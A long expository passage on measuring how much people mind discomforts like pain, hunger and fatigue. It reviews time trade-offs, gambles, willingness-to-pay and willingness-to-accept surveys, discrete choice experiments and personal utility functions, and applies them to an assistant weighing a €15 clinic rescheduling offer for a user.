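Some people refuse to give up any lifetime, which the formula records as a utility of 1, as though the discomfort did not bother them. Two of Lipman and colleagues' 99 students did this throughout. Such refusals seem to be far more common when the discomfort is mild or brief. For *Health-state valuations for pertussis*, Lee, Salomon and colleagues (2005) telephoned Massachusetts adults who had recently had whooping cough and parents of adolescents who had. They asked how much time at the end of their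 lives people would give up to avoid eight weeks of low fever, headache, aches and low energy. At least a quarter of the adults who answered for themselves would give up none. Yet at least three quarters of the adults who answered a separate money question said they would pay $6 or more to avoid the same eight weeks, so refusing to trade lifetime is weak evidence that someone doesn't mind the discomfort.

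The interviewer's first offer also strongly influences people's answers. Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016), in *Influenced from the start*, recruited 1,249 people from a Norwegian online panel and gave 484 of them a lead-time trade-off with one of 11 randomly chosen starting points. These people chose between ten healthy years followed by ten years in a poor health state, and some number of years in full health. The first offer ranged from 10 to 20 healthy years, which corresponds to utilities from 0 to 1. The offer then moved up or down a year at a time until the person was indifferent between the two lives.

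Raising the starting point by a year raised the final answer by about 0.19 years, though it should have made no difference because nobody had to stop there. Between the lowest and highest starting points, the average utility rose by 0.19 when the researchers excluded people who appeared to misunderstand the task, and by 0.37 when they included everyone. Tired or bored respondents who accepted the first offer explain only a small part of this effect, because it was nearly as large when the researchers left those answers out.

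The other 765 people answered the version of the question used for the old British value set. One group started by comparing the poor state with immediate death, and the other started by comparing it with five healthy years. Starting at five years gave values 0.40 higher before exclusions and 0.09 higher after them. A third of those who started with death failed the researchers' checks, compared with 9% of the other group, so starting with death may have confused people as well as anchoring their answers.

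Augestad and colleagues saw no way to correct an answer afterwards, because nobody knows what the person would have said without the first offer. A survey can randomize the starting point so that some of the errors cancel in the average, but an assistant with one user has only one starting point and can't average out the error. The starting point had little effect on the order of the eight states or the relative distances between them, so this bias does less harm when the assistant asks which of two discomforts is worse. The experiment was online, and an interviewer might have made people think harder.

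Avoiding the search altogether also has drawbacks. Feng, Hole and colleagues (2018), in *An exploration of the non‐iterative time trade‐off method to value health states*, showed people 12 unrelated choices, most of them between a long life in poor health and a shorter healthy one. After the first, each choice typically took 10 to 20 seconds. But each choice shows only whether a person's utility is above or below some level, so the method produces values for a group but not for an individual. Depending on the version, between 7% and 23% of people chose the shorter, healthy life all 12 times, so their answers give very little information about their utilities.

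The order of events affects the measured utilities. *Time to tweak the TTO* (Versteegh, Attema and colleagues, 2013) compared five time trade-off (TTO) designs in an online study of 5,208 people. Utilities were on average 0.25 higher when ten healthy years came before the ten years of poor health than when the healthy years came afterwards. *Time trade-off* (Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues, 2013), a review, found no scientific consensus on the best design.

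### What ratings leave out

Rating a discomfort on a line doesn't require people to consider death, gambles or arithmetic, but they tend to avoid the ends of the line, which distorts the result. They place a mild discomfort too far below the top, which makes it look worse than it is, and a very severe one too far above the bottom, which makes it look better.

People also spread their marks over the available space. A user who rates the knee alongside a headache and a cold may put it near the bottom because it is the worst of the three, but could put it near the top if the list also includes a stroke and advanced cancer. The size of this effect depends on the list, so there is no standard correction.

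The more basic problem for an assistant is that rating pain doesn't require the user to trade it against anything, so the assistant can't infer from a knee pain rating of 70 how the user would weigh that pain against an hour's wait.

### Whether people repeat their answers

In the fullest retest of the time trade-off, individuals' answers changed much more than the averages did. In *Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-5L Valuation Techniques*, Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues (2018) had 226 Indonesians value ten health states each and repeat the interview with the same interviewer, on average 20 days later. The average did not change significantly for 82 of the 86 states. The overall average rose by 0.042. In Attema and colleagues' experiment with students, repeated answers within a single session were also about 0.04 higher, so some of the rise may come from getting used to the task.

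Purba's doctoral thesis reports that 31.4% of participants gave significantly higher or lower values across their ten states the second time. Reliability coefficients for individual states ranged from −0.16 to 0.81, and about 60% of them were poor or fair. In 6.3% of cases, a person's two values for the same state differed by at least 1.0, half the length of the scale from −1 to 1.

In a Chinese study, *Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off*, Xie, Wu and Chen (2022) retested 162 people after two weeks and found a coefficient of 0.958, with 59.3% of answers identical. The coefficient is less reassuring than it looks because it pools mild and severe states. People who consistently rate a severe state as worse than a mild one will raise it, even if they are unsure how bad either is. Some participants may also have remembered their earlier answers.

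There is less evidence for the other methods. *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D* reports a coefficient of 0.667 for the standard gamble among 21 people in Lebanon who repeated it after 3 to 4 weeks. In *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons*, ratings were more repeatable than the time trade-off over 3 to 16 days. But *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents* found only weak agreement for all three methods, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.40.

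If answers to a gamble have a standard deviation of 0.25, about the spread among Lipman and colleagues' students, and a reliability of 0.667, then a third of the variance is noise. Each answer would have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.14. The example user lost 0.15 of full health to knee pain, so the error would be about as large as the loss being measured.

### From ten years to one hour

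Suppose the assistant takes the user's answer at face value. Ten years in moderate pain are as good to the user as 8.5 healthy years, so each year of pain loses 0.15 QALYs. At €50,000 per QALY, that loss is worth €7,500 a year, or about €0.86 for each of the year's 8,760 hours.

The clinic's €15 would then seem generous, even though the same user wanted €11 for the hour of pain and €18 with the missed lunch. A more careful interview would not help much. Moving from the lowest to the highest starting point in Augestad and colleagues' experiment would change the hourly price by about €1.08, which is more than the whole €0.86 but too little to affect the decision on a €15 offer. As with the British value set, no answer would lead the assistant to refuse, because even a utility of −1, the lowest that a lead-time question with ten healthy years and ten years of pain can record, would give only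 €11.42 an hour.

Part of the problem is that €50,000 is a public payer's threshold, not the user's own price. For a loss of 0.15 to match the user's €11 an hour, a QALY would have to cost about €640,000. The assistant could instead ask the user to name a price for a healthy year, but few people have experience buying one, and their savings would limit the answer.

Scaling a value from a year down to an hour is just as doubtful. Lee and colleagues asked some people about eight weeks of illness and others about a lifetime of it. If value were proportional to duration, the two groups should have given similar utilities. Parents gave severe cough in their adolescent child a utility of 0.67 for eight weeks and 0.83 for a lifetime, and gave pneumonia 0.67 and 0.82. Each week of illness seemed worse when there were only eight. Adults answering for themselves showed the same tendency, with 0.81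 and 0.92 for severe cough, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Lee and colleagues suggest that people hardly notice the loss of a few days at the end of life, and so give them up freely, but hesitate to part with years. The size of this effect depends heavily on how researchers discount those distant days. The figures above use a rate of 3% a year. Without discounting, the parents' utilities for severe cough were 0.35 for eight weeks and 0.82 for a lifetime. At 10% a year, the order reversed, with utilities of 0.96 and 0.91. The two would be equal at a rate between 5% and 10%. The study shows that assuming simple proportionality is unsafe, but it doesn't provide a reliable factor for converting long states into short ones, and even eight weeks is 1,344 times as long as an hour.

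Duration may change which problem a person minds more. In Versteegh and colleagues' lead-time and lag-time tasks, pain and discomfort lowered utility more than anxiety and depression did when the state lasted five years, but the order reversed at ten years. The differences were small. If the ranking of two problems can change between five and ten years, answers about ten years are a poor guide to whether someone would rather be hungry or sore this afternoon.

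### Questions for discomfort that soon passes

An ordinary gamble on immediate death makes little sense for valuing an hour of knee pain. A user with 40 healthy years ahead, who loses 0.15 of full health while the knee hurts, should accept about a 1 in 2.3 million risk of dying immediately to avoid one hour of it. Hardly anyone can judge odds that small, so researchers have tried several ways to use stakes closer in size to the problem.

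The pertussis survey also asked people to trade away lifetime, but only in small amounts. It asked for the most time they would give up at the end of life to avoid eight weeks of illness now. For severe cough, the median adult offered 14 days. For someone with 40 years to live, that implies a utility of 0.75 without discounting (1 − 14/56), 0.92 at a discount rate of 3% a year and above 0.99 at 10%. The same answer could therefore mean that the cough was a serious burden or almost none, depending on the discount rate. Only 59% of the 515 participants both completed and understood the time trade-off questions.

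A chained gamble replaces death as the worse outcome with an anchor, a temporary state that is worse than the one being valued. In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) used one to value a day with an epileptic seizure. The 302 participants were members of the British public, who imagined the seizures from a description and might value them differently from patients. Each person chose between a day with the seizure for certain and a gamble between a day in perfect health and a day in the anchor state, coded 45433, which combines severe trouble walking and moderate pain with other problems. A separate, ordinary gamble valued the anchor using death as the worse outcome.

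If a person is indifferent between the seizure day and a gamble with a chance *p* of perfect health and 1 − *p* of the anchor, the seizure day has a utility of *p* + (1 − *p*)A, where A is the anchor's utility. The anchor's average utility was 0.318. Someone who gives the anchor that value and accepts at most a 30% risk of it to avoid the seizure gives the seizure day a utility of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.318, or about 0.80. The average utilities were 0.607 for a seizure in which the person stays fully aware, 0.593 for one with impaired awareness, and 0.522 for a tonic-clonic seizure, which involves loss of consciousness and convulsions.

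The order is sensible, and people could compare one day with another, but individual values varied widely, with standard deviations between 0.37 and 0.38. The choice lists moved in steps of ten percentage points, which is coarse for a mild discomfort, and 56% of people found the tasks difficult or a little difficult. Chaining also keeps the assumption about duration, because the gamble that linked the anchor to death concerned ten years in the anchor state, while the formula applies the result to a day. At €50,000 per QALY, a day with a tonic-clonic seizure would come to about €65, which many people would surely find far too low.

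Chained time trade-offs use an anchor in a similar way. *Conducting a Time Trade-Off Study Alongside a Clinical Trial* (Shen, Hill and colleagues, 2018) describes one designed to value the side effects of surgery for a narrowed urethra. In the first stage, the patient compared 14 days with the side effects to up to 14 days in the anchor state followed by a return to perfect health. The interviewer tried 14 days in the anchor state, then 1, then 13, then 2, and so on until the patient found the options equal. In the second stage, the patient compared the anchor with perfect health in an ordinary time trade-off. If 14 days of side effects are as bad as 4 days in an anchor with a utility of 0.4, the side effects reduce utility by 4/14 as much as the anchor does, so their utility is 1 − (4/14) × 0.6, or about 0.83.

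Shen and colleagues made several attempts to find a suitable anchor. The first was debilitating "chronic pain" with no relief, but many testers thought it worse than being dead, which made the second stage unworkable. Shen and colleagues renamed it "severe pain" and changed the description so that the imagined patient could still manage basic self-care. They also found that people began the task without understanding it, so they added practice on three other states and a discussion of the results. Patients in the final study gave the exercise a median difficulty of 2 out of 5, but they had this preparation and an interviewer in the room.

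Lee and colleagues also describe two methods in which people trade something else. In one, the sleep trade-off, respondents say how much dreamless, unrefreshing sleep they would accept to avoid a short illness. Lee and colleagues rejected it for whooping cough because the cough disturbs sleep. It would be just as awkward for fatigue, since an exhausted user might welcome the sleep and accept far more of it than a rested one.

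The waiting trade-off comes from research on unpleasant medical tests. Patients are asked how long they would wait for the result of an imaginary painless test instead of having the real test and getting the result at once. Their answers reflect worry about the diagnosis as well as dislike of the procedure. Lee and colleagues thought the method was useful for diagnostic tests but of limited use for infections.

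### Which questions an assistant could ask

The conventional gamble and time trade-off are unsuitable for an assistant trying to move an appointment. Both require the user to contemplate death when the problem is a sore knee, both need practice and supervision, and no answer would have changed the decision about the €15. A rating takes seconds and could help the assistant notice that the knee is worse than yesterday, but it doesn't provide an exchange rate.

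The first stage of the chained time trade-off is more promising without the second, which brings in death. An assistant could ask how many hours of hunger would be as bad as an hour of moderate knee pain. If the user says two, and the assistant already knows that the user wants €5 to put up with an hour of hunger, the hour of pain comes to about €10. The user has experienced discomfort for these lengths of time. Augestad and colleagues' results also give some reason to hope that starting points will affect comparisons between discomforts less than they affect absolute values, although those results are for much longer states.

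This calculation multiplies errors. If the true price of an hour's hunger is €7, the assistant will undervalue the pain by €4. The calculation also treats the second hour of hunger as no worse than the first, which is doubtful for someone who has already missed lunch. It would be safer to ask about durations close to those in the decision, and to repeat the question on another day with a higher or lower first offer to see how much the answer changes.

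A question about waiting would suit the clinic example well if the wait it offers is comfortable. The assistant could ask how much longer the user would wait at home, without pain and with food, to avoid an hour of pain in the waiting room. If the answer is 90 minutes and the user values an hour of comfortable waiting at €8, avoiding the pain is worth about €12. That is close to the user's true €11, and the assistant would rightly accept the €15 if sandwiches were provided. This version is untested. Some users will also have somewhere else to be, so they could mind the same 90 minutes much more on a working day than on a Sunday.

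Neither question produces a price in euros, so the assistant would still have to learn what this user would pay to avoid an hour of hunger or of comfortable waiting. It could ask directly or infer this from what the user has paid before.

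## Surveys that trade discomfort for money or other features

The simplest way to price a discomfort in euros is to ask people directly. In contingent valuation, researchers describe a discomfort or a cure for it and ask how much people would pay to avoid the discomfort or accept to put up with it. Environmental economists developed the method to value things that nobody sells. An assistant could ask the user how big a discount on the clinic's fee would persuade them to wait another hour.

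### Asking for a price

*Health utilities and willingness to pay in adult patients with coeliac disease* (Angyal, Lakatos and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 312 Hungarians with coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. Patients read descriptions of three lives with the disease and stated what they would pay each month to be in full health instead. They could choose from 16 amounts, up to about €277, or enter another. They also rated each life from 0 to 100 and valued it by time trade-off.

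| Life with coeliac disease | Rating | Time trade-off utility | Mean payment per year | Would pay nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict gluten-free diet, few symptoms | 85 | 0.91 | €648 | 31% |
| Loose diet, some symptoms | 62 | 0.87 | €862 | 15% |
| No diet, weekly symptoms and regular tiredness | 37 | 0.76 | €1,251 | 12% |

Patients rated life without the diet more than four times as far from perfect as life on the strict diet. They would give up 2.7 times as much lifetime to escape the first as the second, but would pay only 1.9 times as much money. Economists call this insensitivity to scope, meaning that the stated price rises too little as the amount of relief grows. Some of the shortfall may have other causes. The strict diet is itself a burden that patients would pay to lose, and those with little money may have been unable to offer more.

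An assistant should be careful about scaling a price to a longer or shorter period of discomfort. If a user would pay €10 to avoid one hour of knee pain and €12 to avoid three, the assistant would calculate an hourly rate of €10 from the first answer and €4 from the second.

Income also affects what people say they will pay. The poorest fifth of Angyal and colleagues' patients averaged €266 a month per household member and the richest fifth €1,642, so 5% of income would be €13 for one group and €82 for the other. This is a problem for a public payer that wants to treat rich and poor patients alike. It matters less for an assistant spending one user's money, because a user with little money has more use for the €15. But the assistant would misjudge what the user would pay if it took a price from richer people, or kept using the same price after the user lost their job.

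A price of zero is harder to interpret. About a fifth of the patients would pay nothing to be rid of their current symptoms. They may have felt well, had no money to spare, or objected to paying for health. Researchers call the last of these a protest answer, and it doesn't show how much the person minds the symptoms. Patients could not skip the question, so some who objected may have answered zero. An assistant that recorded a protest answer as a price of €0 would act as if the user did not mind the pain. Still, more patients would give up money than lifetime, since 60% would not give up any time to escape their current state.

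### Paying and being paid

The €15 offer calls for a measure of willingness to accept, since the clinic would be paying the user. The distinction matters because people usually name different amounts for accepting and paying. *A systematic review of the willingness-to-accept and willingness-to-pay disparities* (Wang, Yan and Li, 2025) gathered 35 comparisons from 28 articles on health. In 29 of them, people wanted more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the median ratio was 1.61.

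The example user needs €18 to take the later slot. At a ratio of 1.61, the same user would pay only about €11.20 to avoid it. An assistant that asked how much the user would pay to avoid the slot would consider €15 generous and accept an offer the user wanted to refuse.

The gap can be much larger for minor discomforts. One survey in the review, by Chilton and colleagues, asked 156 members of the British public about a week of stomach ache and a week of sore throat. The ratio was 11.41 for stomach ache and 9.84 for sore throat. Loss aversion is a more likely cause than limited income, and some people may also dislike the idea of selling their comfort. Limited income is one standard explanation because it restricts what people can pay but not what they can demand. It can hardly account for a tenfold gap over a sore throat, though, since most people could afford to pay more than a token sum.

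Many people refuse to name a price for giving something up. In a British study of cochlear implants for children, 90% of guardians said what they would pay but only 32% said what they would accept. Such refusals can distort the averages. The highest ratio that Wang, Yan and Li found, 29.19, comes from a study of a Nigerian HIV service in which five of 104 patients answered the acceptance question. A later study of similar services by the same lead researcher found a ratio of 0.14.

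The assistant has to ask the acceptance question directly, because multiplying a user's willingness to pay by 1.6 is also unreliable. *Gaining or losing*, a study of primary care in Madrid, calculated the ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay for each of 570 patients. The mean was 1.66, but the median was 1, and the middle half of patients fell between 1 and 2. If a user would pay €11.20, a ratio in that range means their willingness to accept could be anywhere from €11.20 to €22.40, so the assistant can't tell whether the €15 offer is enough.

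Sometimes it isn't obvious which question applies. The clinic could charge €100 and take €15 off for the later slot, or charge €85 and add €15 for the earlier one. The user pays the same under both price lists, but the first presents the €15 as compensation for pain and the second presents it as the price of relief. A user with the prices above would keep the earlier slot under the first list and give it up under the second. Economic theory treats these choices as inconsistent, so it gives the assistant no easy way to decide which one reflects what the user wants.

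### Working out a price from choices

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between described options without having to name a price, and researchers estimate from the choices how much each feature matters to them. *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments* (Bliemer and Rose, 2021) traces the method to experiments from 1931 onwards that tested economic ideas such as indifference curves, which join options a person finds equally good. The method is now the most common way to measure preferences in health care, according to *The evolving landscape of discrete choice experiments* (2025). The test in which language models chose hotel rooms also used it.

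In one question about the clinic, the user might choose between an early slot with mild pain at the full fee and a later slot with moderate pain at €15 off. The next question might raise the discount to €25 or add a missed lunch.

The analysis rests on random utility theory. Each option has a utility *U* = *V* + *ε*. The first part, *V*, depends on the features in the description. The second, *ε*, covers everything the researcher can't see, such as the user's mood or a careless reading of the question. Suppose that

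V = −0.9 × (pain level) + 0.06 × (refund in euros).

If the random parts follow a particular bell-like distribution, called extreme value type 1, the probability of choosing the later slot is

P(later) = e^V(later) / (e^V(later) + e^V(early)).

This is the logit formula. With two options, it depends only on the difference between their *V* values and gives the same S-shaped curve that Cedro and colleagues fitted to language models' answers.

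Moving up one level of pain lowers *V* by 0.9, and each euro refunded raises it by 0.06. A refund of 0.9/0.06 = €15 therefore offsets the added pain, so the user is indifferent and accepts half the time. At €30, the user accepts about 71% of the time. The money value of a feature is its weight divided by the weight of money.

If the survey had estimated the money weight at 0.03 instead, the price of a level of pain would be 0.9/0.03 = €30, although the pain weight is the same. An assistant that relied on this estimate would turn down offers of €15 or €25 for a level of pain.

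Dividing by a small, uncertain number also makes the error lopsided. If the estimate of 0.06 has a standard error of 0.02, the true money weight could plausibly lie between about 0.02 and 0.10, so a level of pain could be worth anything from €9 to €45. A money weight close to zero produces absurd prices, like the one Gemini's choices implied for the hotel club.

The ratio stays the same if people answer more carelessly, because the random part grows and all the weights shrink by the same proportion. Weights of 0.45 and 0.03 describe a much less predictable user than 0.9 and 0.06, but both pairs give a price of €15. The ratio is misleading when something affects the money weight alone.

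In one version of best-worst scaling, a related method, people pick the worst and the least bad from a list of discomforts. If the list has four, those two picks show which is worse in five of the six possible pairs. In another version, people see a single option, such as moderate pain, a missed lunch and €15 off, and pick its best and worst feature. Best-worst scaling and choice experiments seem about equally valid in health research, but they can give different weights. In the second version, the user never says whether they would accept the option, which is a drawback for an assistant. A user could pick the €15 as the best feature and still want to turn the option down.

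### Surveys about pain and exhaustion

*Nepalese Cancer Patients' Willingness to Pay for Improved Quality of Life* (Shahid and Bohara, 2025) used a choice experiment to put a money value on pain. In 2018, interviewers questioned 1,310 patients, 70% of whom had cancer, in four hospitals. Each patient chose three times between two alternatives and their current situation. The alternatives varied in the five areas that the EQ-5D covers, each with three levels, and in a fee with 13 possible values.

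Cancer patients' choices implied that they would pay about 2.61 million rupees ($26,000) to have no problems in any of the five areas, compared with 2.05 million rupees for the other patients. Cancer patients would pay the most to be able to look after themselves, followed by being free of pain, while the other patients would pay the most to be free of pain.

These sums are hard to take literally. Most of the patients had incomes between 10,000 and 30,000 rupees. If those figures are monthly, as seems likely, $26,000 is more than seven years' income even at the top of the range. The ranking of the five areas is probably more informative than the prices, because an error in the weight of the fee changes every price by the same proportion without changing their order.

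Choice experiments that price fatigue in money seem to be rare or missing. The closest recent evidence uses length of life instead of money. In *Valuing health and wellbeing using discrete choice experiment* (Wang, Rowen and colleagues, 2025), 2,463 people in Britain and Australia each made 13 choices between two imaginary lives of one to ten years. Thirteen items, including pain and exhaustion, described each life, and most of them came from the short EQ-HWB. Half of the respondents saw the health items first and the other half saw the wellbeing items first. Dividing each weight estimated from these choices by the weight of a year of life gives the loss of utility on the QALY scale.

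| Utility lost, British respondents | Health items first | Wellbeing items first |
|---|---|---|
| Mild pain | 0.044 | 0.081 |
| Moderate pain | 0.111 | 0.144 |
| Severe pain | 0.294 | 0.283 |
| Very severe pain | 0.373 | 0.441 |
| Often exhausted | 0.041 | 0.084 |
| Exhausted most or all of the time | 0.059 | 0.030 |

The steps between pain levels are very unequal. In the first column, the step from moderate to severe pain loses 0.183, about four times as much as the step from none to mild. So a single price of €15 per level would be too high for some steps and too low for others.

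The weights for exhaustion are much less reliable. With the wellbeing items first, constant exhaustion appears less bad than frequent exhaustion, and its weight is not significantly different from zero. If an assistant knew that a user valued avoiding an hour of moderate pain at €11 and used this table to price an hour of exhaustion, it would get about €5.80 from the first column and €2.30 from the second. The weights are also for years of illness and may not apply to one afternoon.

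Another recent survey used prices closer to everyday ones. Fabian, Brown and Cisneros (2025), in *Exploring pain management preferences*, asked 301 Californians aged 40 or over to make 16 choices, each between two pain treatments and no treatment. The treatments cost from nothing to $25 a time and varied in type, access, side effects, addictiveness and how much pain remained afterwards. They used the weights estimated from these choices to predict how people would divide between opioids and cannabis under five policies. Doubling the price of opioids was predicted to move more people away from them than halving the price of cannabis or running any of the three information campaigns.

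Choosing a painkiller is a medical decision, but the survey's design has a weakness that would also affect an assistant. It grouped pain into bands, with "moderate" covering 4 to 7 on a ten-point scale. A treatment that reduced pain from 7 to 4 would count as giving no relief, though most people with a sore knee would pay something for it.

### How the survey affects the price

Many respondents don't weigh every feature. Only a little over a quarter of those in Wang, Rowen and colleagues' survey said they considered all of the information all of the time, and 18% focused on how long each life lasted. Suppose half the people in a clinic survey ignored the refund and the other half had a money weight of 0.06. Fitting one set of weights to everybody would give a money weight of roughly 0.03 and a price of €30 for a level of pain, which would be wrong for both halves.

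It is even harder to tell from one person's answers whether they are using a simplifying rule. Someone who always picks the less painful option may care a great deal about pain, or may be using that rule to finish the survey quickly.

The range of amounts on offer can have a similar effect. A €20 refund looks large in a survey where refunds run from €2 to €20, but ordinary in one where they run from €2 to €40. People who judged a refund only by its place in the range would respond about half as strongly to each euro in the second survey, so the estimated price of a given level of pain would roughly double. Few people are likely to be so extreme, but an assistant should still use amounts close to those the user will face.

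The weight people give a feature can also depend on which other features the survey lists. In earlier choice experiments with the nine items of the short EQ-HWB, respondents ranked a sense of control over daily life among the top five. When Wang, Rowen and colleagues added vision, hearing, sleep and support from others, control fell to near the bottom. A user's weight for hunger could likewise depend on whether the survey mentions pain.

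Evidence on whether the order of features affects the results is mixed. Only a few of the 78 weights differed significantly between the two orders, and chance alone would produce about four. But small shifts in many weights can add up. For British respondents, the worst possible state had a utility of −0.634 with the health items first and −0.791 with the wellbeing items first.

Long surveys let people learn the task but also tire them. Bansback, Hole and colleagues (2014), in *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, planned for this by placing the same questions at the start, middle and end of different versions. Tiredness should then make later answers more random. Ten choices each from a medium-sized sample, or 15 each from a smaller one, gave results similar to those from the full sample. Tiredness distorts the estimated trade-off if it makes people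 fall back on a simple rule, but not if it only adds noise.

Answering too quickly is another warning sign. Bansback and colleagues excluded 17% of those who started the choices for finishing the whole survey in under three minutes. Wang, Rowen and colleagues flagged more than a quarter of their respondents for rushing either the survey or a single choice. Researchers can drop these people and recruit others, but an assistant with only one user can't do that when the user is in a hurry.

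### Why ten choices are not enough for one user

Choice experiments combine answers from many people to estimate weights. Bansback and colleagues needed at least as many different choices as weights, and their fullest model had up to 62 weights. They wrote 120 choices and divided them among 1,799 people, each of whom answered 15, too few to determine that person's own weights.

One person's answers give an imprecise estimate even in the simplest case. Suppose an assistant wants to estimate only the price of one level of pain, and asks the user to accept or refuse ten refunds from €0 to €45 in steps of €5. If the user's true weights are 0.9 for the pain and 0.06 for each euro, the true price is €15. With ten answers, the usual large-sample formula for a logit model gives a standard error of about €12.50. Halving that error would take 40 questions.

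The error is so large because these weights describe someone who decides quite erratically and would refuse even €30 about 29% of the time. A more consistent user would need fewer questions, as would an adaptive survey, which chooses each question based on earlier answers. But each extra feature adds at least one weight to estimate.

Hierarchical models get around the shortage by borrowing information from other people. They assume that individual weights vary around a group average, and estimate the average, the spread and each person's position together. In a simplified version with normal errors, the estimate for one user is

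w × (price from own choices) + (1 − w) × (group average), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

τ is the standard deviation of true prices across people, and *s* is the standard error of the user's own estimate. With τ = €8 and s = €12.50, *w* is 0.29, so the group average counts for more than twice as much as the user's own answers. If the group average is €15 and the user's choices imply €40, the model estimates the user's price at about €22.

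Lowering the estimate to €22 is sensible on average, because noise accounts for part of the figure for most people whose ten answers point to €40, but it works badly for people who really are unusual. A user with a true price of €40 would usually get an estimate that is far too low, and an assistant using €22 would accept a €30 offer on their behalf. With 100 choices from the same user, *w* would rise to 0.80 and the estimate to €35. Until then, the assistant serves the most unusual users worst, and they may well include people with severe or lasting pain.

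Shahid and Bohara used a model in which weights vary from person to person. They estimated that about 80% of cancer patients disliked their current situation and about 20% were content with it. A hospital planner could use these proportions, but an assistant would still need to know which group its user belonged to.

### How well surveys predict real health choices

Survey choices have no real consequences for respondents, so researchers have compared survey predictions with what the same kinds of people later did. Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, found 14 such studies and combined the results of ten. Most of the studies were about whether people would take up a service such as a vaccination or a screening test.

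In the pooled results, the models correctly predicted the choices of 89% of people who took up a service (the sensitivity, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 95%) and 52% of people who declined (the specificity, with an interval of 32% to 72%). An earlier review of fewer studies, *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018), found a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 34%.

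These models were good at recognising people who would say yes, but they recognised only slightly more than half of those who would say no. If an assistant service with the same accuracy handled an offer for 100 users, half of whom would want to refuse it, it would accept for about 69 of them, and 24 of those acceptances would be wrong.

The improvement since the earlier review may be smaller than it looks. Three of the ten studies came from one lead researcher, and without them specificity falls to 39%. Results also varied widely between studies. One Dutch survey correctly identified 145 of the 155 people who declined a flu vaccination, while another, on bowel cancer screening, identified only 3 of the 48 who declined. The screening survey's predictions were still correct for 90% of people overall, because nearly everyone took the test, but predicting that everyone would take it would have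 been correct for 92%.

Decisions about vaccinations and screening tests are very different from decisions about everyday pain and hunger. The closest case in the review is a study of pain relief in childbirth by Ozdemir and colleagues. They gave 248 women in a Singapore hospital a survey with ten choices each, then compared the survey's predictions with hospital records. The predictions matched the women's actual decisions 60% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, and underestimated how many would have an epidural. Zhang and colleagues point out that people in a calm state often misjudge how they will choose in an intense one. If this applies to milder discomfort, a user who answers questions about hunger just after lunch may put too low a value on avoiding it.

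Surveys can also understate how much people value convenience. In a Dutch study of hospital choice, a model based on survey answers predicted that 58.5% of breast cancer patients would go to a hospital known for its superior care. Only 21.7% did, and most chose one nearby. An assistant that learned from similar answers might send its user across the city for a benefit that the user would, in practice, give up for a shorter trip.

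None of the 14 studies tested whether the money values hold in real life. Correctly predicting who accepts an offer does not show that the values are right, since values of €15 and €30 for an hour of pain both predict that a user will accept €100. The predictions differ only for offers between €15 and €30, where the assistant most needs a reliable figure. *Preferences for digital health services among patients with chronic kidney disease*, a recent Chinese choice experiment, states that its money values show relative trade-offs, not necessarily what patients would pay. Testing whether an hour of pain is worth €15 to someone would require choices involving real pain and real money.

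## Methods that measure one person at a time

Choice surveys need many respondents because each answer gives little information. A quicker way to learn about one person is to ask them directly how much each kind of problem matters and how bad each level of it is. Their answers produce a personal utility function, a formula that gives their utility for every state the questionnaire can describe. Health economists developed this approach to build value sets from smaller samples, but an assistant could use the individual formula.

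### Building a personal utility function

Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *A new method for valuing health*, developed the approach in face-to-face interviews that lasted 46 minutes on average. Schneider, van Hout and colleagues (2022), in *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool*, turned it into an online survey for the EQ-5D-5L. The main steps are:

- The person ranks the worst level of each dimension, such as extreme pain or being unable to walk, by how much they would want to avoid it.
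- They give each dimension a swing weight, which is the importance of moving it from its worst level to its best. The top-ranked dimension gets 100, and they score the others against it from 0 to 100.
- They rate slight, moderate and severe problems on a scale from 0 (extreme problems) to 100 (no problems).
- They compare several states with being dead, and the state they find equally bad gets a utility of 0. Someone who prefers even the worst state to being dead marks its position on a line instead.
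- The program adds up the losses from all the dimensions.

For a state *h* with five dimensions, the formula is

V(h) = 1 − a × [w₁(1 − p₁/100) + w₂(1 − p₂/100) + … + w₅(1 − p₅/100)].

Each *w* is a swing weight divided by the total of all five swing weights, so the *w* values sum to 1. Each *p* is the person's rating of the state's level on that dimension. The factor *a* rescales the values so that being dead has a value of 0.

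Suppose the user with the painful knee gives pain 100 points, mobility 90, anxiety or depression 80, self-care 70 and usual activities 60. The total is 400, so pain has a weight of 100/400 = 0.25. If the user rates moderate problems at 60, moderate pain on its own loses 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. If the state the user finds as bad as being dead loses 0.8, then *a* is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Moderate pain therefore has a utility of 1 − 1.25 × 0.10 = 0.875, and the worst state has a utility of −0.25.

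A swing weight is meaningful only for a specified range. The user could care about saving €50 less than about ending extreme pain but more than about ending slight pain. An assistant that asked only whether comfort matters more than money couldn't use the answer.

### Putting money on the list

An assistant can add money as another dimension and skip the step that finds which state is as bad as being dead, since it doesn't need that to move an appointment. Suppose the user scores going from severe pain to none for an afternoon at 100, and saving €50 at 40. The relief is then worth €50 × 100/40 = €125. If the user scores the saving at 60 when asked again two weeks later, the relief is worth only about €83. If someone offered the user €100 to put up with the pain, the assistant would refuse based on the first answer and accept based on the second.

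Both prices assume that the value of money is linear, so €125 is worth 2.5 times as much to the user as €50. But the user only judged €50. Relief that scores 100 is worth more than €125 if each further euro matters a little less, and it could be worth less than €125 if €100 would clear an overdue bill.

As in a choice experiment, a low weight on money makes the price unreliable. If the saving scores 20 but the user could easily have said 10 or 30, the relief could be worth anywhere from €167 to €500. If the saving scores 80, the same error gives a range of only €56 to €71. An assistant should therefore ask about an amount that matters roughly as much to the user as the relief does. Better still, it could raise the amount until the user scores both at 100. This finds the user's indifference point without assuming that the value of money is linear.

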